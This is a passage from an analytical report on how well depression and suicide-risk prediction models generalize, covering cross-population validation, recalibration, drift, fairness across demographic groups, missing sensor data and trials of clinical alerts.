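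The team also compared its results for the nine earlier methods with those in the original papers. On new students from the same dataset, balanced accuracy averaged 16 points lower than originally reported for depression at the end of term and 23 points lower for weekly depression. Some of that gap may come from data the team had to leave out, such as Bluetooth and call logs. The missing data can't explain the further drop between datasets, because both tests used the same features.

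#### GPS data from students and from the wider public

Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, applied the same procedure to two groups who used the same mood-tracking app on Android phones. They calculated 170 features from two weeks of each person's GPS data and trained models to detect at least mild depression, as measured by surveys in the app. The AUC was 0.82 among 57 students at one university and 0.57 among 5,262 app users across the United States.

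Müller and colleagues trained new models for each group, so they did not test a frozen tool. Their result is in one way more discouraging than a frozen model failing in a new group. A frozen model might fail because it learned the wrong weights, which retraining would fix, but these models were trained on thousands of people from the new group and still did little better than guessing. Models using age, gender and other background facts did slightly better than those using GPS, with an AUC of 0.59.

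The 0.82 is also less certain than the paper's margin of 0.03 suggests, because that margin reflects variation across 100 random splits of the same 57 students. With so few people, the 95% interval would run from about 0.71 to 0.93 even if half of them were depressed. The students took part in spring 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting campus life, while the national data ended that February.

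One possible remedy is to train separate models for people who are more alike. Müller and colleagues tried this with demographic groups, and the AUC averaged 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved around didn't help either. Müller and colleagues suggest that students at one university share rules and timetables as well as an age group, so a departure from routine is a better sign of how a student feels.

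#### Training on two studies at once

In *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked whether data from one group can help a model work in another. They combined CrossCheck, a study of 61 people with schizophrenia and related disorders, with StudentLife, a study of 48 students. The two studies shared few questions, so the models predicted self-reported sleep quality and stress, not depression.

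The team tested each model on one person at a time, after training it either on the rest of that person's study or on both studies. They repeated this with 432 combinations of settings and counted how often the model did significantly better than predicting the average answer.

| Outcome and test group | Trained on one study | Trained on both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sleep, CrossCheck | 6% | 16% |
| Sleep, StudentLife | 4% | 8% |
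| Stress, CrossCheck | 6% | 20% |
| Stress, StudentLife | 2% | 4% |

Combining the data helped more often than not, but at least 80% of the settings still failed to beat the average. The lowest error was about the same with or without combining. The training data always included other people from the test person's own study, so the results don't show how a model would do in a completely new group. In StudentLife, only 15 people had enough answers to test the sleep models, and only nine had enough to test the stress models.

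These studies date from 2021 and 2022, and later work has not overturned their findings. The 2026 audit of interview datasets described earlier found similar failures in models based on text and voice. The most recent study to report good results across different populations used wearables, but its design does not settle the main question.

### An AUC of 0.82 that partly reflects the study site

In *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*, Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues combined data from 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 psychotherapy outpatients in Germany. All wore the same model of Garmin watch for two weeks. The researchers counted a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as depression. A model using only the watch data reached an AUC of 0.82 on test data set aside from the combined group.

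Depression was far more common at one site than at the other:

| | Students | Outpatients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Depressed | 47 | 82 |
| Not depressed | 140 | 13 |
| Share depressed | 25% | 86% |

A rule that called every outpatient depressed and every student well would be right for 222 of the 282 people, or 79%, the same accuracy as the watch model. Hehlmann and colleagues tested site as the only predictor and got an AUC of 0.78.

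In 58% of the pairs that the AUC compares here, the depressed person is an outpatient and the person without depression is a student. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by identifying the outpatients, who were older on average and kept different hours. Even if it did no better than chance within each site, its AUC would be about 0.78.

Adding the watch data to a model based on site alone raised the AUC to 0.85, so the watch data probably carry some information about depression. If the combined model always ranked outpatients above students, an AUC of 0.85 would require an AUC of about 0.69 within sites, but that is only a rough guess. Calculating the AUC separately for each site would measure this much better, though the German figure would be very imprecise because only 13 outpatients were not depressed.

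The reported sensitivity and specificity also need checking. The paper's table lists a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 65% for the site-only rule, but the counts above give 64% and 92%, so the two columns are probably swapped. If so, the watch model had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 83%, which means it was better at recognising people without depression than people with it. The paper concludes the opposite, and its text gives 79% for both measures.

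None of this was external validation, because people from both sites were in the training data. Hehlmann and colleagues say the uneven numbers limited their ability to train on one site and test on the other. They also say that mixing the two groups was the study's main limitation, and they ask for larger, more balanced studies.

### Why accuracy falls in a new setting

A model can fail on new people because their data look different or because the same data mean something different. Someone who spends all day at home may be depressed, looking after children, working remotely or in bed with flu. Morgado adds that the meaning of a movement pattern can depend on a person's job, income and culture. Adjusting the GPS readings can't correct for these differences if the model has no information about which of them apply.

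Different devices add differences to the data that are unrelated to behaviour. In the two-university GLOBEM study, one university measured sleep and activity with a Fitbit, while the other estimated them from the phone's motion, sound and light sensors. A simple model trained on data from 50 students identified which of the four datasets a student's data came from with 97% accuracy. Rescaling each feature to the person's own usual range reduced the accuracy to 68%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

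Operating systems matter too, because iPhones and Android phones record different data. One of the nine methods in GLOBEM originally used a separate model for each operating system. Adler and colleagues had to drop several types of data because only one of their two studies had recorded them in a usable form. They also warn that new phones and software can change how well a model predicts.

Seasonal change is a less tested cause of poor performance. Both GLOBEM studies collected data only in spring, so it can't explain their poor results, but a tool used all year would also have to cope with it. In the review by Shen and colleagues, 19 of the 42 studies collected no more than about a week of data per person, which is too short to capture a change of season. Hehlmann and colleagues did not control for season, so it may explain some of the difference between their sites.

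The mix of patients can change accuracy even when everyone uses the same device. The Dutch study excluded students who scored 14 or more on the PHQ-9 at screening, while the German outpatients averaged 15. Telling severely depressed outpatients from healthy students is easier than telling mild depression from exhaustion among patients in a doctor's waiting room.

The two-university GLOBEM study tried to separate some of these causes:

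| Test data | Best AUC |
|---|---:|
| The other university | 0.531 |
| The other year, both universities | 0.542 |
| The same students in the other year | 0.616 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that differences between individuals matter most. This fits the evidence on personal models, but the last row is based on only 81 students. The models were also trained on those students' earlier depression scores, so part of the gain may come from identifying people who are usually depressed.

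### When recalibration is enough

Sometimes a model ranks new patients well but gives them risks that are all too high or too low. Recalibration corrects the risks and keeps the rest of the model. The simplest version adjusts for a different prevalence:

New odds = predicted odds × (odds of being a case in the new population / odds in the development data)

Suppose a developer built a model with data from a group in which 20% of people were depressed, and a clinic uses it on a group in which 5% are. The odds of depression are 0.25 in the first group and 0.053 in the second, so the clinic corrects for the difference by multiplying each predicted odds by 0.053/0.25, or 0.21. A predicted risk of 30% becomes 8%. This correction works if the sensor data for cases follow the same distribution in both groups, the same is true for non-cases, and only the proportion of cases differs.

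The same formula corrects for the effect of balancing the training data. When cases are rare, developers often add copies of them or remove non-cases until the groups are more equal. If half the training data are cases but the true rate is 1%, the model will give a person at average risk a 50% chance of being a case. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had used such methods for 41 of the 167 models, and only one of these was later recalibrated.

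If the predicted risks are also too extreme, as often happens after overfitting, a second correction adjusts their spread:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(predicted odds)

Here a shifts all the risks up or down, and a value of b below 1 pulls high and low risks towards the middle. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the rate observed at about that score, while never giving a higher score a lower risk. It needs more cases than the other two methods.

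Two validations found extremely poor calibration in a health-record model by Walsh and colleagues that predicts suicide attempts within 30 days. In the second validation, isotonic regression improved the calibration. A health-record model by Simon and colleagues that predicts attempts after general medical visits underestimated risk at a new centre, and recalibration improved its estimates.

Errors at the top of the scale matter most if the tool flags only the people with the highest scores. Simon and colleagues' models for suicide death overestimated risk by a factor of two to four in the top 0.5% of patients. A service that flagged that group because of its predicted risk would be relying on the least accurate part of the scale. OxMIS also overestimated risk, but mainly for patients with a predicted risk above 5%, who made up only 1.3% of one validation sample, so the error hardly affects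 a clinic with a threshold of 1%.

Recalibration can't fix a model's poor ranking of people, because it leaves the order of the scores essentially unchanged. Suppose a tool has an AUC of 0.57, as in the national GPS sample, and the prevalence is 10%. If the scores follow bell curves and the calibration is perfect, 90% of people will get a risk between about 7% and 14%. Those risks would be correct but would affect few decisions. The developer would need better signals or a new model.

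A recalibrated model also needs another test on different people, because the clinic has now used its own data to adjust it.

### Watching for drift after release

A tool that passes external validation can become less accurate later, which is called drift. GLOBEM includes an extreme example from the pandemic, as students' daily steps fell by nearly half in the 2020 and 2021 datasets. When Xu and colleagues trained models on the years before the pandemic and tested them on the years after it began, and then did the reverse, the best balanced accuracy was 0.528. But testing on a single left-out year gave only 0.547, so the pandemic can't be the main reason the models failed.

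The share of people the tool flags is the easiest thing to monitor. Suppose a service screens 1,000 different people each month, 10% of whom are depressed, using a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It should expect about 170 flags a month, and with only chance variation the number would usually fall between 147 and 193.

| Change after release | Flags per 1,000 people |
|---|---:|
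| None | 170 |
| Specificity falls to 80% | 260 |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 150 |

If an update to the watch software halved the recorded step count and caused extra false positives, the service would notice within a month. It could easily overlook the fall in sensitivity, even though the tool would now miss 40 depressed people per 1,000 instead of 20. The service would have to interview more than 400 unflagged people to detect that fall reliably. A monitoring plan should therefore include regular interviews with a random sample of unflagged people, as well as counts of flags, missing data and device types.

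Before releasing a new version, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored data and compare the flags. This would catch a mistake in the developer's code but not a change in the phones, because the stored data came from older phones.

A forecasting tool will also seem to overestimate risk if the calls that follow a flag prevent some suicide attempts, because fewer flagged people will then attempt suicide. Recalibrating the model to those lower rates could push people who still need a call below the threshold. The service should record who received help and take that into account before changing the model.

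### Language models that read sensor data

Some systems from 2026 try to avoid the problem by not training on sensor data. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general-purpose language model two 14-day records of a student's sleep, activity, movement and phone use, taken at least 50 days apart. Using separate prompts, the model describes the changes in each area with the help of summaries of published research, combines the descriptions, and then estimates how the student would now answer two questions about depression. It also receives the student's answers from the start of the period.

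The task was to say whether the score had improved, stayed the same or worsened, so guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.33.

| Method | GLOBEM (124 students) | College Experience (40 students) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best model trained on labelled data | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Best earlier language-model method | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| OAK-Mind | 0.57 | 0.52 |

This result is encouraging because labelled sensor data are scarce and the trained models had only 290 and 93 examples to learn from. But it is uncertain, because OAK-Mind's plain accuracy in the smaller group was 52%, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 67%, which includes the best trained model's 48%.

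Ji and colleagues also don't report how well the starting score alone would predict change. On a scale from 0 to 6, a student who starts at 0 can't improve and one who starts at 6 can't get worse, so a simple rule based on that score might predict fairly well. They also counted any one-point change as improvement or worsening, though a change that small may mean little to a clinician.

A system that needs no training data can still fail in a new group. In OAK-Mind's prompts, more outings count as a possible sign of improvement, which may be wrong for a new mother or someone who has just lost a job that kept them at home. Both test groups were college students, one group had only iPhone users, and every record was complete. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the system would work with other people, other devices or incomplete data.

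Freezing such a system means fixing the language model, the prompts, the number of runs and the setting that makes its answers vary from run to run. This one ran on GPT-5.4, and the published figures are averages of five runs, so a clinic would also need to know how often the same student gets a different answer. If the provider withdraws the language model, the clinic needs to validate the replacement as a new tool.

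Other systems depend more on the group they were tested in. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose which phone data to look up for 50 cancer survivors. The model predicted whether they wanted to change how they were feeling, not whether they were depressed. Its balanced accuracy was 0.65 with past data and phone sensing, and 0.74 when it could also read that moment's diary entry. The system also looks up similar moments from other participants and the answers they gave, so a clinic with different patients would first have to collect such answers from them or show that the cancer survivors' answers work just as well.

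## Comparing errors across groups and handling missing data

A tool can do well in a new population as a whole and still fail some of the people in it. Overall sensitivity mostly reflects the largest group, and it usually leaves out anyone for whom the tool had too little data.

Suppose the invented tool with an AUC of 0.75 gives higher scores to people who move less, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 office workers and 1,000 warehouse workers. In each group, 100 people are depressed. Office workers move less because they sit at work, so their scores are half a standard deviation higher than the warehouse workers', whether or not they are depressed. The clinic applies one threshold to everyone, which gives an overall specificity of about 89%.

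| | Office workers | Warehouse workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Depressed people flagged | 47 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Other people flagged | 136 of 900 | 57 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 28% |
| Specificity | 85% | 94% |
| PPV | 26% | 33% |

The tool misses 72 of the 100 depressed warehouse workers, and it wrongly flags more than twice as many office workers. The AUC doesn't show this, because it is 0.75 within each group and 0.74 for everyone together. Across the groups, however, a depressed warehouse worker outscores an office worker who isn't depressed only 63% of the time, while a depressed office worker outscores a warehouse worker who isn't depressed 85% of the time.

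Here the clinic could fix the problem by setting a separate threshold for each group. If both thresholds gave a specificity of 90%, each group would have a sensitivity of 37% and a PPV of 29%. But this works only because depression is equally common in the two groups.

### Why the error rates can't all match

If a tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, it has the same LR+ in both, so its PPV differs between them whenever prevalence differs. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that never flags a non-case.

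Now suppose that 20% of group A and 5% of group B are depressed, and the clinic can set a separate threshold for each group. The table shows three ways to set the thresholds.

| What the clinic keeps equal | Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity and specificity | A | 37% | 90% | 48% |
| | B | 37% | 90% | 16% |
| PPV | A | 68% | 68% | 35% |
| | B | 6% | 99.5% | 35% |
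| The risk at which it flags people (20%) | A | 68% | 68% | 35% |
| | B | 12% | 98% | 27% |

The last option has the highest net benefit in each group if a false positive is a quarter as bad as a missed case. It treats people at the same risk alike, yet sensitivity, specificity and PPV all differ between the groups. A reviewer therefore can't reject a tool just because one of these measures is unequal. Which difference matters most depends on what happens after the tool flags someone.

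A model that predicts suicide attempts from health records shows the conflict in real data. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) describes a test of the model by Papini and colleagues on 1.4 million mental health visits in Northern California. The AUC was about 0.85 overall and varied little between racial and ethnic groups. But at 95% specificity, sensitivity ranged from 28% among American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 48% among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

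The model had its lowest sensitivity for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, missing 72% of the visits that preceded an attempt. This group also had the highest attempt rate, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits. If specificity within the group was 95%, about 10% of its flags were correct. At the same specificity, only 6% of flags would be correct in a group with the average rate of 6.5 per 1,000, even with the highest sensitivity in the study. So flags for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were probably more reliable than average.

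Simple fairness rules can mislead when groups have different rates of suicide attempts. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of people flagged in each group and applied a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as unfair. A perfect tool would fail that test whenever one group's attempt rate was less than four-fifths of another's.

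Summary statements also need checking. The abstract of *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* reports that performance was maintained across demographic groups, but the number of high-risk patients a clinic would have to screen to find one attempt ranged from 176 to 407 depending on race. The PPV was therefore more than twice as high in one racial group as in another.

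### When the same phone behaviour means different things

In the office and warehouse worker example, the score ranks people equally well within each group. The problem is harder to fix if a behaviour is associated with a higher risk of depression in one group and a lower risk in another, as may happen with low mobility in new mothers.

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, looked for such reversals in data from 650 Android users across the United States. They used two weeks of GPS data, screen unlocks and estimated sleep to predict whether a person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. About 46% of the scores were that high, partly because the study deliberately recruited people with symptoms. The best model had an AUC of 0.55 on people not in the training data.

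The model did slightly worse than guessing within some groups, with AUCs of 0.46 for both unemployed people and people with family incomes below $20,000, and 0.45 for uninsured people. To find the direction of the errors, Adler and colleagues compared people across groups, as in the warehouse example. A depressed person with a job outscored a healthier person without one only 43% of the time. A healthier unemployed person correctly scored below depressed people from other groups only 38% of the time.

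Overall, the scores were too high for people who were older, female, Black, unemployed, on a low income or receiving disability benefits. They were too low for people who were younger, male, White, employed, insured or on a high income. A single threshold would therefore tend to cause more false alarms for the first set of people and more missed cases among the second. The pattern for Black participants was less clear. After adjustment for age, income and the other characteristics, those without depression scored slightly too high and those with it slightly too low.

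These adjusted differences were small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They still changed the ranking because the model barely separated depressed people from others.

Several behaviours had opposite associations with depression in different groups. The figures below show how the odds of depression changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Lower odds of depression | Higher odds of depression |
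|---|---|---|
| More phone use in the morning | Aged 18 to 25 (× 0.46) | Aged 65 to 74 (× 1.8) |
| More regular daily movement | Employed (× 0.85) | On disability benefits (× 1.6) |
| Time spread more evenly among places | Income $60,000 to $99,999 (× 0.71) | Income below $20,000 (× 1.4) |
| More time travelling | Insured (× 0.86) | Uninsured (× 1.4) |

If the two income groups were the same size, a model that ignored income would show almost no link between depression and how people divide their time among places, because the groups' opposite associations would cancel out. In the study, the better-off groups were larger, so the model learned their pattern and applied it to everyone.

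Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for stressful reasons, such as sorting out government payments. The data come from 2019 to 2021, when going out to work could mean exposure to COVID-19, so the reversals may be weaker now. Some reversals could be due to chance, because the team compared dozens of behaviours across about 20 groups, and only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74. The mobility results are more convincing because they go in the same direction for people who were poor, uninsured or on disability benefits, though these groups overlap.

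### Suicide models and race

The best-known evidence of racial differences comes from health records, not sensors. Coley and colleagues (2021) used nearly 14 million mental health visits at seven US health systems to predict suicide within 90 days. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on data from half of the patients and tested them on the rest. *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports the models' AUCs.

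| Patients | Visits followed by suicide, whole dataset | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 2,134 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race not recorded | 313 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

Sensitivity differed much more. When the logistic regression flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, it caught 62% of visits followed by suicide among White patients, 28% among patients with no recorded race and 10% among Black patients (95% confidence interval 0% to 23%). At a stricter threshold that flagged 5% of visits, one of the models identified nearly half of the suicides among White patients but about 7% among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research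 Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021).

The 10% sensitivity for Black patients is lower than their AUC of 0.775 would suggest. If scores follow bell curves, that AUC gives a sensitivity of about 42% at 90% specificity. The difference suggests that Black patients' scores were lower overall and that few of their visits reached the shared threshold. The lower scores could be partly correct, because the recorded suicide rate after Black patients' visits was about a fifth of the rate for White patients, and a calibrated model should give lower scores to a group at lower risk.

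But the recorded rate may be wrong. Coley and colleagues point out that coroners may misclassify some suicides in these groups as accidents, and that Black patients are less likely to receive a diagnosis or treatment for a mental health condition. If so, both the predictors and the reference standard are biased, and even the measured sensitivity may be inaccurate.

The model seems to have ranked American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly by risk. Their recorded suicide rate was close to that of White patients, so a low rate can't explain the result. The evidence is weak because the test data probably contained only about ten of this group's 21 visits that were followed by suicide. The reported interval for their AUC, 0.51 to 0.69, looks too narrow for so few cases.

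These were also not the models in clinical use. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute reports that its health system in Washington State uses a model that predicts suicide attempts, and that a similar audit of that model found no racial or ethnic disparities. Each model needs its own audit, even when the models use similar records.

### What to do about unequal errors

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the easiest remedy. It works well if scores are shifted but still rank people properly within each group, as with the office and warehouse workers, but it can't help if the ranking is poor. Coley and colleagues tried race-specific thresholds, and NEI's *Suicide Risk Prediction Tools Fail Certain Populations, Including People of Color* reports that sensitivity rose in some groups and fell in others. Lowering a group's threshold also exposes more of its low-risk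 members to calls or interventions they don't need.

Thresholds based on race raise a further objection, because two patients with the same score would receive different care. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. A health system could argue that separate thresholds correct a disadvantage, but it would be taking a legal risk.

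Setting thresholds by race also raises an ethical objection, because race is a rough stand-in for factors such as poor access to care, and whether a patient is flagged would depend on what someone had entered in a form. In Coley's data, patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate of any group, and a race-based rule would have no threshold for them. Thresholds based on age or job avoid some of these problems, though age thresholds may also fall under discrimination law.

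A separate model for each group can learn different patterns, which a separate threshold can't do. Adler and colleagues favour models for specific populations. But separate models for demographic groups didn't help Müller and colleagues with GPS data, so demographic categories may be the wrong way to divide people. Small groups also provide few cases. In the study by Josselyn and colleagues, only one Black patient in the primary care test data and 12 in the mental health data attempted suicide, which is too few to build a model or tell how well an existing one works.

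It's also hard to predict which groups need their own model. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024), Haroz, Rebman and colleagues tested two existing health-record models at an Indian Health Service site where 94% of patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. The primary care model from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems, predicted suicide attempts within 90 days with an AUC of 0.81. A model from Vanderbilt University reached 0.68, hardly better than the 0.66 for the site's existing screening. Both models needed recalibration.

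NIMH's *Predictive models show promise in preventing suicide* reports a figure of 82% for two models developed for the Indian Health Service. If that figure is an AUC, as seems likely, a tailored model performed almost no better than the better of the two borrowed ones. Yet the same network's primary care model had an AUC of only 0.67 when Josselyn and colleagues tested it at a Massachusetts health system where White patients made 86% of primary care visits. Testing a model locally is more informative than comparing the racial mix of the two populations.

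When Haroz and colleagues set the model at the Indian Health Service site to the same sensitivity as the existing screening, about 37%, staff would have had to evaluate 50 flagged visits to find one followed by an attempt, compared with 39 for screening. The model's AUC of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean it should replace screening. Its advantage is that it can use a lower threshold to find attempts that screening misses.

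More data from underrepresented groups would help with both training and testing, but researchers need about 100 cases in each group to estimate sensitivity reasonably precisely. Black participants made up 9% of the sample in Adler and colleagues' study. If a new study recruited in the same proportion and 10% of participants were depressed, it would need more than 10,000 people to include 100 depressed Black participants. Deliberately recruiting more people from smaller groups is much cheaper. But extra records would not correct missing diagnoses or misclassified deaths.

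The remaining choice is to restrict the tool's approved use to people for whom it has been shown to work. This avoids giving everyone else a false sense of safety and encourages the developer to do the missing studies. But it may withhold a useful service from the people who already get the least care, and if the restriction follows racial lines, it raises the same objections as separate thresholds. Coley thinks health systems should pause before adopting any model that performs poorly in some groups. That seems right when a clinic can instead ask everyone a few direct questions.

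### When data are missing because the person is ill

Someone who becomes depressed may stop charging their watch, leave their phone in a drawer or ignore the app. The data then disappear just when the tool should detect a change. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance of a gap depends on what the researchers are trying to measure.

Suppose a patient is depressed on 60 of 300 days and doesn't wear the watch on half of those days and a tenth of the others. A researcher who drops the incomplete days keeps 30 depressed days out of 246, so the share of depressed days falls from 20% to 12%. The depressed days that remain are probably the milder ones, when the patient could still put the watch on. Filling the gaps with the patient's usual values may be no better, because it makes the worst days look ordinary.

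Missing data can also exclude whole participants. Adler and colleagues left out 288 of 938 participants (31%) because they missed the depression questionnaire in at least one of the six reporting weeks. This was a reasonable way to separate differences between groups from the effects of missing answers, but it means the AUC of 0.55 applies only to people who kept answering for 16 weeks. In Auerbach and colleagues' study, if a teenager had switched off the phone for most of the week before an attempt, the analysis would have left that week out.

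Another invented example shows how much this can inflate sensitivity. A tool screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. It has too little data for 40% of the depressed people and 15% of the others. Among the people with enough data, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 48 | 77 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 688 | 700 |
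| No result | 40 | 135 | 175 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The developer could truthfully report a sensitivity of 80% among people with a result. But the tool flags only 48 of all 100 depressed people, so a clinic that does nothing about missing results should expect a sensitivity of 48%. The share of people with no result has to appear beside the accuracy figures, separately for cases and non-cases.

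Calculating the true sensitivity requires researchers to interview people whose devices sent no data, and some of them won't answer the phone. If nobody interviewed the 175 people without a result, the true sensitivity could be 80% if none of them were depressed, or about 32% if half were. A developer can report this range when the missing interviews can't be completed.

#### Using the gaps as a signal

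In the table, 23% of the people with no result are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone. A missing result therefore has an LR+ of about 2.7, which makes it weaker evidence of depression than a flag from this tool but similar to a flag from many sensor tools. If a nurse also called everyone without a result, the clinic would reach 88 of the 100 depressed people, but the number of people called who weren't depressed would rise from 77 to 212.

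In MONDY, Schreynemackers and colleagues included patterns of missing data in their models. Before filling in missing values, they created daily markers for sensor dropout, low coverage, gaps mainly in the day or the night, and runs of absent days. These markers helped to predict the ratings of four patients. Unanswered surveys were also informative in Wang and colleagues' study of psychiatric inpatients.

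The markers solve only part of the problem, because the MONDY team still had to drop every day without an evening rating. Without a record of how the patient felt on those days, the model can't learn whether a silent phone meant a relapse or a late night out. The team also excluded four patients who had too few valid days, and gaps may have mattered most for them.

Gaps in the data also have causes unrelated to illness, such as an old battery, a prepaid plan that has run out or a workplace that bans phones. Morgado notes that missing data in passive sensing vary with social and demographic factors, and that published models rarely account for this. A tool that treats gaps as a warning sign may therefore raise more false alarms among people with cheaper phones. A software update that stops the app from recording in the background could cause hundreds of flags in one night.

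People may also switch off tracking because they no longer want it. If that raises their risk score and leads to a call, the tool penalises them for withdrawing consent. A fairer first response to a gap in the data is a short message asking whether the device is working and whether the person still wants to take part. The clinic should also count how many people in each group get no result, because a tool that is equally sensitive across groups when it has data will still miss a larger share of cases in a group whose phones often send none.

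## Testing whether flagging people helps them

A tool can make few mistakes in every group and still leave people no better off. For a flag to help, someone has to see it, decide to act, reach the person and offer something that works, and the person has to accept it.

Suppose a depression tool flags 1,000 people, 300 of whom are depressed. Staff act on 90% of the flags and reach 70% of those people by phone, and half of the depressed people they reach start treatment. If one in five of those treated recovers because of the treatment, about 19 of the 1,000 flagged people benefit. A better model that found 330 depressed people among 1,000 flags would help two more. Keeping the original model but raising the share who start treatment from half to three-quarters would help nine more.

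REACH VET, the veterans' programme that flags patients from their health records, shows how much can go missing on the way. McCarthy and colleagues recorded what staff did about each month's flags:

| Share of flagged veterans | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% |
| Clinician re-evaluated the veteran's care | 46% | 88% |
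| Staff tried to make contact | 43% | 86% |
| Staff succeeded | 32% | 61% |

In March 2017, soon after the national launch, two-thirds of flagged veterans had no successful contact. Flagging could hardly have helped them, even though the model was equally accurate for them.

### Silent running, a pilot and a trial

Testing normally starts with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data but the people treating the patients don't see its flags. The team checks that data arrive on time, counts the flags and compares them with what happens to the patients. This can reveal problems that don't show up in stored data, such as a diagnosis code that reaches the record a week after the appointment.

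If the team interviews people during silent running to check the flags and finds someone in danger, the interviewer has to act, even though the flag stays hidden. Before the first interview, the team needs to decide who will respond and how quickly.

The next step is a small supervised pilot in which a few trained staff see the flags and check each one before anyone contacts the patient. They record how long each flag takes to handle, how many people they reach, how many accept help and how many object to the contact. The team should also write down in advance what would make them stop the pilot. A pilot can show that a clinic has too few nurses for the calls, but it is too small to show that the calls help or are safe. If flagging seriously harmed one in 100 flagged people, a pilot with 50 flagged people would miss that harm about 60% of the time.

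The last stage is a randomised trial that measures what happens to patients. In the most efficient design, researchers randomise only the people the tool flags, and staff see the flag for half of them. Any later difference between the two halves is due to the flag and the care that followed. This design can't detect harm to people without a flag, such as false reassurance. To measure that, researchers have to randomise whole clinics to use the tool or not, which takes more people.

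The size of a trial depends mostly on the outcome. These are approximate numbers for a 90% chance of detecting an effect:

| Outcome | Effect to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|---:|
| PHQ-9 score (standard deviation of 5) | 1 point | 530 |
| Suicide attempt within a year, usual risk 5% | 17% fewer | 13,000 |
| Suicide attempt within a year, usual risk 0.8% | 17% fewer | 83,000 |

Ross and colleagues assumed the 17% benefit for follow-up calls and found the calls cost-effective at a risk of 0.8%. A trial in people at that risk would need about 166,000 flagged participants, which may explain why researchers often measure something easier.

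Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues tested alerts to clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, 2025). McCarthy and colleagues compared veterans' outcomes before and after REACH VET began. Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues tested whether telling people their screening result helps them (*The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*, 2024).

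| | Vanderbilt | REACH VET | DISCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the flag | Health records | Health records | PHQ-9 answers |
| Randomised | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clinicians' actions | Main outcome | Measured | Not measured |
| Service use | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Symptoms | Only suicidal thoughts noted in records | Not measured | Main outcome |
| Suicide attempts | Measured, but too few people | Measured | Not measured |
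| Deaths | Too few people | Measured | Not measured |

None of the three used passive sensing.

### Alerts to clinicians at Vanderbilt

The Vanderbilt team planned the trial using results from an earlier silent run of its model. The team expected about 15 patients a week in each group and got between 11 and 12.

The trial took place in three kinds of neurology clinic between August 2022 and February 2023. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a raised risk of suicide, but these clinics did not routinely ask about it. When a patient checked in, the model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If this was 2% or more, the computer randomised the visit to one of two alerts. The interrupting alert opened a window on the clinician's screen and put a notice in the panel that summarises the patient's record. The other alert was only the notice, which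 read "elevated suicide risk score" and showed more if the clinician hovered over it.

The ethics board let the team proceed without asking patients for consent, because a consent form that mentioned suicide could have prompted the conversations about suicide that the researchers wanted to count.

The model triggered an alert at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

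| | Interrupting alert | Notice only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The rate was about 11 times as high, which Walsh and colleagues overstate as 18 times by treating an odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8) as a ratio of rates.

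Both groups had some kind of alert, so the only comparison with no alert comes from the same clinics a year earlier, when clinicians recorded an assessment at 8% of visits by similar patients. The rate was lower with the notice, but the notice is unlikely to have reduced assessments. The trial seems to have counted only assessments that followed a click on the alert, while the earlier figure came from a search of all the notes. If so, the rise from 8% to 22% understates the effect of the interrupting alert.

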